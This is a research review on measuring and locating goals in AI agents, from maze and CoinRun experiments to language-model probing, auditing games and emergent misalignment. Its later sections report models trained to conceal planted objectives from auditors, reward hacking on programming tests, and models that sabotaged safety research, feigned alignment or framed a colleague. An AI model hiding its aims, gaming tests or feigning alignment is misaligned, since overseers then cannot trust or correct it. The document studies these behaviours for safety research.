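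To make a prediction from *U*, the observer also needs to assume how competent the agent is. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence and otherwise assume as little as possible about the behaviour. For a single choice, this gives each action *a* in situation *s* a probability *p*_β(*a* | *s*) proportional to e^(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)), where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the utility to be expected from the action. If β is 0, the predicted agent acts at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably. For a sequence of choices, *Q* also takes later choices into account. The score is

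MEG_*U* = max_β E[ Σ ( log *p*_β(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*k*) ) ].

Here *k* is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what the agent actually does. The observer uses the β that best predicts the agent's actions.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, smells which side the cheese is on, and goes to the correct side 90% of the time. Utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction gives the correct side a probability of 0.9, which requires β to be about 1.1. When the mouse chooses correctly, the prediction beats a random guess by log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.5, or about 0.85 bits. When it chooses wrongly, the prediction does worse than the guess by about 2.32 bits. On average, the prediction beats the guess by 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits.

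| Share of choices towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

As the last row shows, a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it, because *U* helps predict the behavior of both. MacDermott and colleagues point out that multiplying the score by a sign would distinguish the two. Scores add up over decisions, so longer tasks can provide more evidence of a goal. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and an agent always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect.

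The formula gives the perfect lookup table the same score as a player that searches, and Dennett's account also treats the two alike. The formula can detect a habit only if the environment varies. A mouse that turns left out of habit scores the full 1 bit if the cheese is always on the left, but 0 if the cheese is on either side equally often, because the mouse is then right only half the time.

When observers don't know which utility function to test, they can search a large set for the one that best predicts the agent's actions. They must also decide what the utility may depend on. If it may depend on the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest score, because its actions perfectly fit the goal of acting that way. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes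 would reveal little.

They also tested the method in a small grid with a cliff, where the agent earned reward in a goal region of one to four squares. As the region grew, the score for the true reward fell, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest squares in the region, so its goal appeared to be reaching only those squares. Researchers who didn't know the true reward could have attributed too narrow a goal to the agent.

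### Separating goals from ability

An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to measure only the second cause. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

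In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error. Suppose two random blocks reach 15 cm on average, the model could reach 17 cm by fully using its measuring skill, and it reaches 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly but fully uses the skill it has would score 1, even if its tower were shorter.

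To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers first gave it the parts of the task separately. They recorded its errors when it only had to estimate a block's height, then simulated 10,000 towers built from estimates with errors of that size. They tested eight models available in early 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating height was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

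Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance only somewhat. The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. The score also differed from ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o stacked blocks almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the arrangement.

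These conclusions depend on several assumptions. A model must understand how the parts of the task fit together, or a lack of planning ability will look like a lack of effort. It must also try at least as hard on the short tasks as on the long one. The score concerns only the goal stated in the prompt, and a model that later training has taught to be brief may measure too little because it is pursuing another aim. Repeated measurement can also look like pursuit of the goal when it isn't, as when some of the weaker models took the same measurement many times because they were stuck in a loop.

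### What behaviour leaves open

Many goals fit the same behaviour. An agent that turns left may want something on the left or want to avoid something on the right. A reward of 0 for everything is compatible with any behaviour, because every policy then earns the maximum reward. The goal an observer attributes to an agent also depends on the beliefs they attribute to it, so a wrong goal combined with wrong beliefs can still fit the behaviour.

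Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer about what an agent will do in a new environment, even under favourable assumptions. They assume that the observer knows the agent's utility, that the agent always chooses what its internal model predicts will be best, and that this model is right about the effects of every decision in the training environment.

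In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Unmeasured patient characteristics affect both blood pressure and recovery. The system then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level. The training data don't show how this change would affect patients whose blood pressure would otherwise have been different. Two internal models can therefore make the same predictions about everything that happened in training but different predictions about the new patients.

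| Treatment | Good outcomes in training, both models | With the second drug, one model | With the second drug, other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

A system with either model prefers B in training. With the second drug, it would keep choosing B under one model and switch to A under the other, even though its goal is the same. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the advantage it expects from B, measured as a difference in success rates, could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Observing its behaviour therefore narrows the possible range, which would otherwise be −1 to 1, but doesn't rule out either choice. Observing the system in several environments narrows the range further. If observers know that something will change but not how, they can't rule anything out.

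Prediction is even harder when the goal is uncertain. Suppose the system has learned its own notion of health instead of the measured one. If we don't know how the two are related, we can't use its past behaviour to narrow down its choices with the second drug. But if its own notion counts at least 90% of the measured good outcomes as good, the range widens only slightly, to between −0.64 and 0.82. Even imprecise knowledge of how training shaped the goal can therefore narrow the predictions a lot.

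Observers can learn more about an agent by experimenting on it than by only watching it. Richens and colleagues could recover an agent's model of its environment because they could give it any goal and see what it chose. Arghal and colleagues note that researchers who can design any environment can also, in principle, identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent sees everything relevant, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly. Language models do not meet these conditions.

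### Objections to measuring goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first consider a maze without any cheese, where no behavior gets a mouse more cheese than wandering at random. The formula of MacDermott and colleagues gives every mouse in this maze a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so it doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. This is true, but it is a problem only if we take a score of 0 to mean that the mouse has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as a measure of evidence, so a score of 0 here means only that the mouse's behavior in this maze is no evidence that it wants cheese.

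Deciding how finely to describe a goal is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, any food or relief from hunger. Experimenters can separate some of these possibilities by offering other food or feeding the mouse first, but there is always a finer distinction they haven't tested. The problem also arises in practice. In the cliff grid, a goal narrower than the agent's true reward fitted its behaviour well.

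Another difficulty is that the formula assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond to it strategically. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and an observer can't interpret the move without knowing what each mouse expects of the other. Some methods drop the assumption, but their calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

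Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They recommend observing agents in realistic simulations instead, though they accept that existing measures can be useful in suitable settings. Their argument is convincing against any single number for how goal-directed a system is. It is weaker against narrower claims, for example that a mouse will follow the cheese to new places in this maze but won't follow other food. Such a claim depends on how researchers describe the options, but the mouse's behaviour can still prove it wrong.

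Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will settle what its goals are. A system can reach an outcome without representing it. They cite a study in which neurons in mice tracked progress through a task rather than a particular goal. Different systems can also implement the same goal in different ways. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

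This result shows that a goal needn't leave the same pattern in the weights of every network, but researchers may still be able to find a goal in one particular network. The classifier received only raw weights from many separately trained networks, whereas researchers who study a single agent can record its activations in different situations, edit them and observe where the agent goes.

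## The search for goals inside trained agents

Researchers looking for a goal inside an agent need some idea of what the goal might be. They can't reliably infer it from the reward that the designers chose, because an agent can get the full reward during training while pursuing a different goal.

### One reward, several possible goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers later put coins in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

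Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in new circumstances but earns little reward, because it seems to pursue something else. This differs from the problem of a badly chosen reward, where an agent scores well by doing something its designers didn't want.

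Pursuing the wrong goal is also different from incompetence, and the researchers propose a way to tell the two apart. They calculate how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing a reward, averaged over many possible rewards, and compare this with how probable the path would be if the agent were following a fixed rule with no aim, averaged over many rules. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a policy that kept walking to where the goal used to be was goal-directed. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was about 7%.

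More varied training helps, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level then went to coins anywhere in the level. But designers have to know which features to vary. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

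In another maze, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it is carrying.

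The CoinRun agent also had a critic, whose value estimates would have been a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right and passed through all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Since moving right is not an outcome, this behaviour may be closer to a habit than to a goal.

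### The cheese in the maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internals of one of the networks from the earlier study. The network has 3.5 million weights and finds its way through mazes to a piece of cheese. It receives an image of the maze at each step and has no recurrent state. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right.

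The researchers ran the network on about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose at a fork between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for path length, which suggests that the cheese attracts the network more when it looks close.

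About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid laid over the maze. The researchers inspected them by eye and found 11 that were strongly active where the cheese was. To check whether the network used these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and recorded the most probable move at the fork. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the move mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese. The 40% is a larger effect than it appears, because moving the cheese doesn't always call for a different turn.

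The researchers could also redirect the network by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The network then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how reliably this worked, they removed the cheese, calculated the probability of each move on the direct path to a target square, and took the geometric mean. In 13 × 13 mazes, the result averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Because these figures are probabilities per move, the chance of completing a whole path is lower. On a path of ten moves, a mean of 0.695 gives a chance of 0.695¹⁰, or about 2.6%, of reaching the target without a pause or a detour.

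The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, so the network's old destination still influenced its path. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The researchers didn't find those parts.

They then tried to weaken the attraction. They recorded the network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference while the network ran. This made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. A similar vector for the corner worked only when added, which made the network more likely to head there. The two successful edits also worked when applied together, which suggests that the cheese and the corner influence the route through partly separate mechanisms.

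### A language model in a grid world

The maze network got its destination from training, but a language model can get one from its prompt. Arghal and colleagues also examined the activations of their model, GPT-OSS-20B, which sometimes went out of its way for a useless key. The model received the whole grid as text, one token per cell, and reasoned in writing before each move. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids, and from 100% without walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model, unlike the CoinRun agent, wasn't relying on a bias towards one direction.

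When the useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model also reached the goal less often, in 71.4% of runs compared with 75.5% when there was no key.

To find out what the model represented, the researchers recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. A probe then used these activations and the coordinates of one cell to predict what the cell contained. A non-linear probe was right about 70% of the time. For 11 × 11 grids, the paper reports 75.7% for this probe and 39.1% for a linear one, while a poster by Arghal and colleagues shows 74.7% and 31.6% and gives 39.1% as the linear result for 15 × 15 grids. The large gap in both versions means that the information isn't stored in a simple linear form, and it leaves some doubt about how much of the map the non-linear probe computed itself.

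The decoded maps were blurred. The probe labelled the goal cell correctly in 83–99% of cases, depending on grid size, but also labelled many nearby cells as the goal. On 15 × 15 grids, only 7% of the cells it labelled as the goal were correct. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model has a coarse map. However, they trained the probe on equal numbers of each kind of cell, while a real grid has only one goal, so the probe would label too many cells as the goal. The most probable goal cell in each grid was, on average, less than two steps from the true one.

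If the model's map is inaccurate, a move that is wrong on the true grid might be right on that map. The researchers worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% to 88.4% across grid sizes and wall densities. They infer that many of the model's errors come from a poor map rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

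This is plausible, but overall the decoded map explains the model's moves less well than the true grid does. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the true grid. If the model were acting on the decoded map, we would expect the opposite. The researchers suggest that choosing a single position for the agent and for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they accepted moves that suited any of several likely positions, the decoded maps did better than the true grid. But accepting more positions makes more moves count as right, whatever map the model uses.

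Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to read the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder had to produce all ten at once, so it could not build a plan from its own earlier guesses. Its accuracy for the next move rose from 41.5% before the model reasoned to 66.5% afterwards, which isn't surprising, since by then the model has usually written down its chosen move. Over the same period, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. Sequences of five or more moves were also easier to decode before the reasoning than after it.

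Using activations from before the model began reasoning, the decoder got the next five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard because routes often continue in a straight line. A decoder that could read only the first move, with 41.5% accuracy, could do about as well by repeating it. If the model kept going in the same direction 65% of the time at each step, this decoder would get all five moves right in 0.415 × 0.65⁴, or about 7.4%, of cases. Larger decoders didn't do consistently better, so the decoder was probably not solving the maze itself. The results are good evidence that the activations contain the next move, but weaker evidence that they contain a long plan.

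In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced every layer, either at the tokens that show the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing a single layer at the tokens between prompt and answer, where the probes had read the map, didn't change the moves. Replacing every layer at the grid's own tokens is much like showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't reveal which internal state the model uses to choose its moves.

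### Why a decoded goal location is not yet a goal

In both the maze network and GPT-OSS-20B, researchers found a representation of where the agent's destination was. This is information about the world, which an agent can have without wanting to go there. A mouse that avoids cheese has to track it as carefully as a mouse that seeks it, and a probe for the cheese's position would work equally well on both.

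Showing that the representation affects behaviour doesn't show that it is a goal either. If an experimenter shifted the represented cheese to another corner, both mice would change course, one towards the new position and the other away from it. The edit would change where each mouse believes the cheese is, but not its attitude to cheese. The same is true of the cheese channels. Mini and colleagues note that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese.

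The maze network probably moves towards the cheese because of its later weights, which turn activity in the cheese channels into moves towards the location that activity represents. These weights are the same in every maze. Editing the channel activity can therefore send the network to a different square, but it does so by making the network act as if the cheese were there.

GPT-OSS-20B allows a more direct test, because the destination comes from the prompt and the model's activations have to represent it. Researchers could keep the grid the same but tell the model to reach the key instead of the goal square. This should change the activations that represent the goal and leave those that represent only the map roughly the same. If researchers then copied the changed activations into a run with the original instruction, the model should head for the key from any starting point, finding a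 route around the walls.

### Hiding an objective for others to find

Researchers usually don't know what goals a network has, so they can't easily tell whether a method for finding them works. One solution is to train a model to have a particular objective, then ask people who haven't been told the objective to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such an auditing game with a language model in 2025. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the hidden objective as reward-model sycophancy, which means pleasing the models that score a language model's answers during training.

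Marks and colleagues trained the model on documents that described the behaviour, and also trained it to conceal its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. One successful method was to inspect which sparse-autoencoder features were active. Other methods made the model write the user's next message or continue plain text outside a conversation, because a model that has learned to hide something as an assistant may reveal it in another role.

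Four teams are too few to compare methods, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each of the resulting 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was correct.

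| Tool added to ordinary chat | Auditor's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up varied chats in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or edit activations did worse than the best prompting tools. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the auditor followed false leads.

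The auditor also failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, sparse-autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked only general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, features about AI governance helped it discover a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without them. It succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two prompting tools.

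Tests that give the auditor less to do have produced more favourable results. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found that many techniques helped an auditor discover facts that models had learned to deny knowing. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations beat other interpretability tools at uncovering such secrets. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand, and a feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. But they ranked features by comparing transcripts in which the model pursued the objective with transcripts in which it did not, and an auditor who didn't know the objective couldn't sort the transcripts this way.

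### What a planted objective can teach

Results from planted objectives depend heavily on how researchers plant them. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles still identified the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Their average accuracy was 41.1% for models trained with one method, but 16.3% for models that learned the quirk by imitating those models' answers. It was 10.8% when the researchers mixed the quirk into a model's original preference training, which is closer to how an unplanned quirk might arise.

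These results suggest that planted objectives are unrealistically easy to find, but planting an objective can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting often damages a model's other abilities. They examined 19 models with a logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words. The lens revealed the planted quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). The success rate on planted objectives therefore can't be used as an estimate for unplanted ones, because it could be too high or too low.

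Auditing an ordinary model also differs from auditing one with a planted objective because the auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and so can't tell a failed search from a correct negative result. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results by comparing a model with its version from before the objective was planted, but an ordinary model often has no comparable earlier version. Tests with planted objectives are most informative when a method fails, because a method that misses an objective that training has deliberately strengthened gives little reassurance when it finds nothing in another model.

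The AuditBench auditor succeeded if it could describe what a model tended to do, even if it identified no internal state. Such a description doesn't establish that the model has a goal, because many of the planted behaviours, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, don't require the model to represent any outcome.

### Scoring the cases

The same four questions can be asked of each agent:

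- **Content:** does an internal state specify an outcome, and not just where something is?
- **Causal effect:** does changing that state redirect the agent?
- **Combination:** does the agent combine its aim with new information before it has tried anything out?
- **Persistence:** does the state last, or does the network rebuild it, for as long as the agent pursues the outcome?

The table includes the Sokoban network for comparison.

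| Case | Content | Causal effect | Combination | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | None identified | No state tested | Handles new obstacles but not a moved coin | Keeps moving right, but no state identified |
| Maze network | Position of the cheese | Yes, but the edits redirect it only partly | Often finds moved cheese, less often far from the corner | Rebuilt from each new image |
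| GPT-OSS-20B | Rough map and next moves | Only when researchers replace every layer | Handles new grids, but sometimes fetches a useless key | Not tested, since the whole grid stays visible |
| Planted objectives | Some features name the objective | Training changes behaviour, but audits need not test a state | Not tested by devaluation | Stored in the weights |
| Sokoban network | Targets and routes, but no known state for a finished level | Strong for routes | Plans for new layouts, but no test with a worthless target | Routes last between moves |

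The Sokoban network has the strongest scores, but mostly for its plans. The maze network comes closest to having an editable destination, but the edited state can also be described as a belief about cheese. The planted objectives have the clearest content, since some features respond to text that names the objective. But a feature for a dessert brand could represent the brand as a topic without representing the aim of promoting it.

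The low scores for content may partly reflect how these agents were trained. An agent that always has the same goal doesn't need to represent it in its activations, because its weights can turn every situation into moves that serve that goal. But an agent given different goals at different times needs activations that distinguish them. Agents that take instructions, including language models, are therefore a better place to look for a goal that researchers can read and change.

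## What reward training changes in language models, and what keeps them on a task

A language model takes its instructions from a prompt, but its weights determine how it carries them out. Reward training adjusts weights already shaped by training on prediction. If it only teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, the internal states that guide a reasoning model should already exist in its base model. If it instead builds new abilities, researchers have to look for the states behind them in the finished model.

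### Marking answers against each other

When a program can check the answers, a common training method is GRPO, which has the model answer the same question several times. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. Suppose one of four answers is right and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong answer is 0.25 below. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43, so the right answer's advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58.

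| Right answers out of four | Average reward | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | – |

The group's average reward serves as the baseline, so the method needs no critic. A correct answer in a mostly incorrect group is strongly reinforced, while a group of answers that are all correct or all incorrect has no effect on the model. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The program checks only the result, so an answer that passes by a trick gets the same reward as an honest one.

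### New machinery or better timing

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could reproduce by steering its base model. They studied nine reasoning models: four trained by reward alone, four trained to imitate another model's written reasoning (distillation), and one trained by imitation and then by reward.

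For each reasoning model, a small sparse autoencoder sorted the sentences of its reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds. The researchers then trained one steering vector for each kind, to make the base model's next token more like the reasoning model's. In the hybrid, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model processes the same text. Where the two would produce different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine the kind of step, and a program adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The table shows results on MATH500, a set of math problems, for three models that started from a Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion weights.

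| How the reasoning model learned | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Imitation, then reward | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three sets of problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reward. The paper reports 11% for the models trained by imitation, but its detailed results give that figure only when the mixed model is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8%. For the reward-trained models, the program steered 5–12% of tokens. In two of these models, choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and steering with random vectors made the base model perform worse than no steering.

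Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation teaches new ones. The evidence supports this for the models they tested, but all four reward-trained models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and in the OctoThinker experiment, Qwen models already corrected themselves before reward training. A base model without such habits might need to learn more. For the two larger reward-trained models, the vectors also recovered only 49–60% of the gap on the two harder sets of problems, so reward training may have added abilities that the vectors don't capture. The researchers acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could partly reflect a failure to find the right vectors.

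*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models learn to backtrack, or abandon one approach and try another, by using representations the base model already had. The researchers ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning written by a distilled version of it. They averaged the base model's activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, then subtracted its average activation over all the reasoning. Adding the resulting vector to the distilled model made it write words such as "wait" much more often. Neither this vector nor one made from the distilled model's own activations had that effect when added to the base model.

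The two vectors pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.74), so both models seem to have the representation, but only the distilled one uses it to backtrack. The vector didn't directly raise the score of "wait", and it was often active when the model didn't backtrack, so it can only be part of the mechanism. The result also comes from a single model trained by imitation rather than reward. Still, it shows that training can connect an old representation to a new behaviour, so classing what a model learns as either new or old is too simple.

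### Misaligned personas

Training on a narrow task can also strengthen a whole style of behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They tested the models on 44 prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

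Training by reward also produced broad misalignment. When the researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, its misalignment increased as training went on. Some of the models trained this way described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a set of written examples, so Wang and colleagues suspect that broad misalignment is easy to produce because the model already represents it.

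To look for such a representation, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on text by morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a model to play one. Steering towards this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it made the misaligned versions behave better. The change in its activity also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

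Pretraining gives a model many characters to imitate, because people write in the voices of many kinds of character. Making a character who enjoys giving harmful advice more active raises the probability of every bad answer in the training data, so one adjustment improves the score on all of them. It also changes answers to questions that never appeared in training. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm. Different features led to different faults. The toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while one sarcasm feature did increase factual errors.

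Later studies support the claim that the personas come from pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The study also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the worry that researchers find such features only because they start from a misaligned model. It extracts the persona directions before any misaligned training and compares editing these directions with making matched random edits.

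A persona feature guides action over long stretches of text but doesn't specify an outcome, so it is closer to a temperament than to a goal, much like the emotion concepts in Claude. It can also change quickly. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on correct code for 35 small updates, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%.

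The toxic persona feature could serve as an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. But the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for. When they ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but an auditor who didn't know which behaviour to look for would have had to recognise them in that longer list.

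### What a model learns from cheating

Developers often reward cheating by accident. For example, a model may get full reward for passing a programming test without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack in the company's training environments became misaligned more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that these models sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned, among other things. When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated but did not become more broadly misaligned.

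In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and got weaker results. They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming tasks. When the prompt described the possible cheats, all four models learned to cheat, and in the most misaligned runs they misbehaved in 4.0–6.4% of tests. In another version, the models first learned about the cheats from about 70,000 artificial documents. The Olmo models then learned to cheat and misbehaved in 5.7–12.8% of tests, but the GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat.

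Most of the misbehaviour in the second version came from one scenario, in which the model could frame a human colleague. The most misaligned Olmo model framed the colleague 65% of the time. However, a copy of that model trained without the opportunity to cheat also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating may not explain all of the increase.

Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to pass. By the end of training, nearly all of its answers were cheats and it had become more misaligned. With inoculation prompting, it still cheated but behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in their models.

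Inoculation prompting presumably works because the update strengthens whatever made the model cheat in that context. If the prompt forbids cheating, a disobedient character is more likely to cheat, so training favours that character. An obedient character can also cheat if the prompt permits it. This protection may be limited. *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 paper, argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that a model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training.

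Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the reassuring belief in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. After they trained it by reward as before, its misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1 was between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents.

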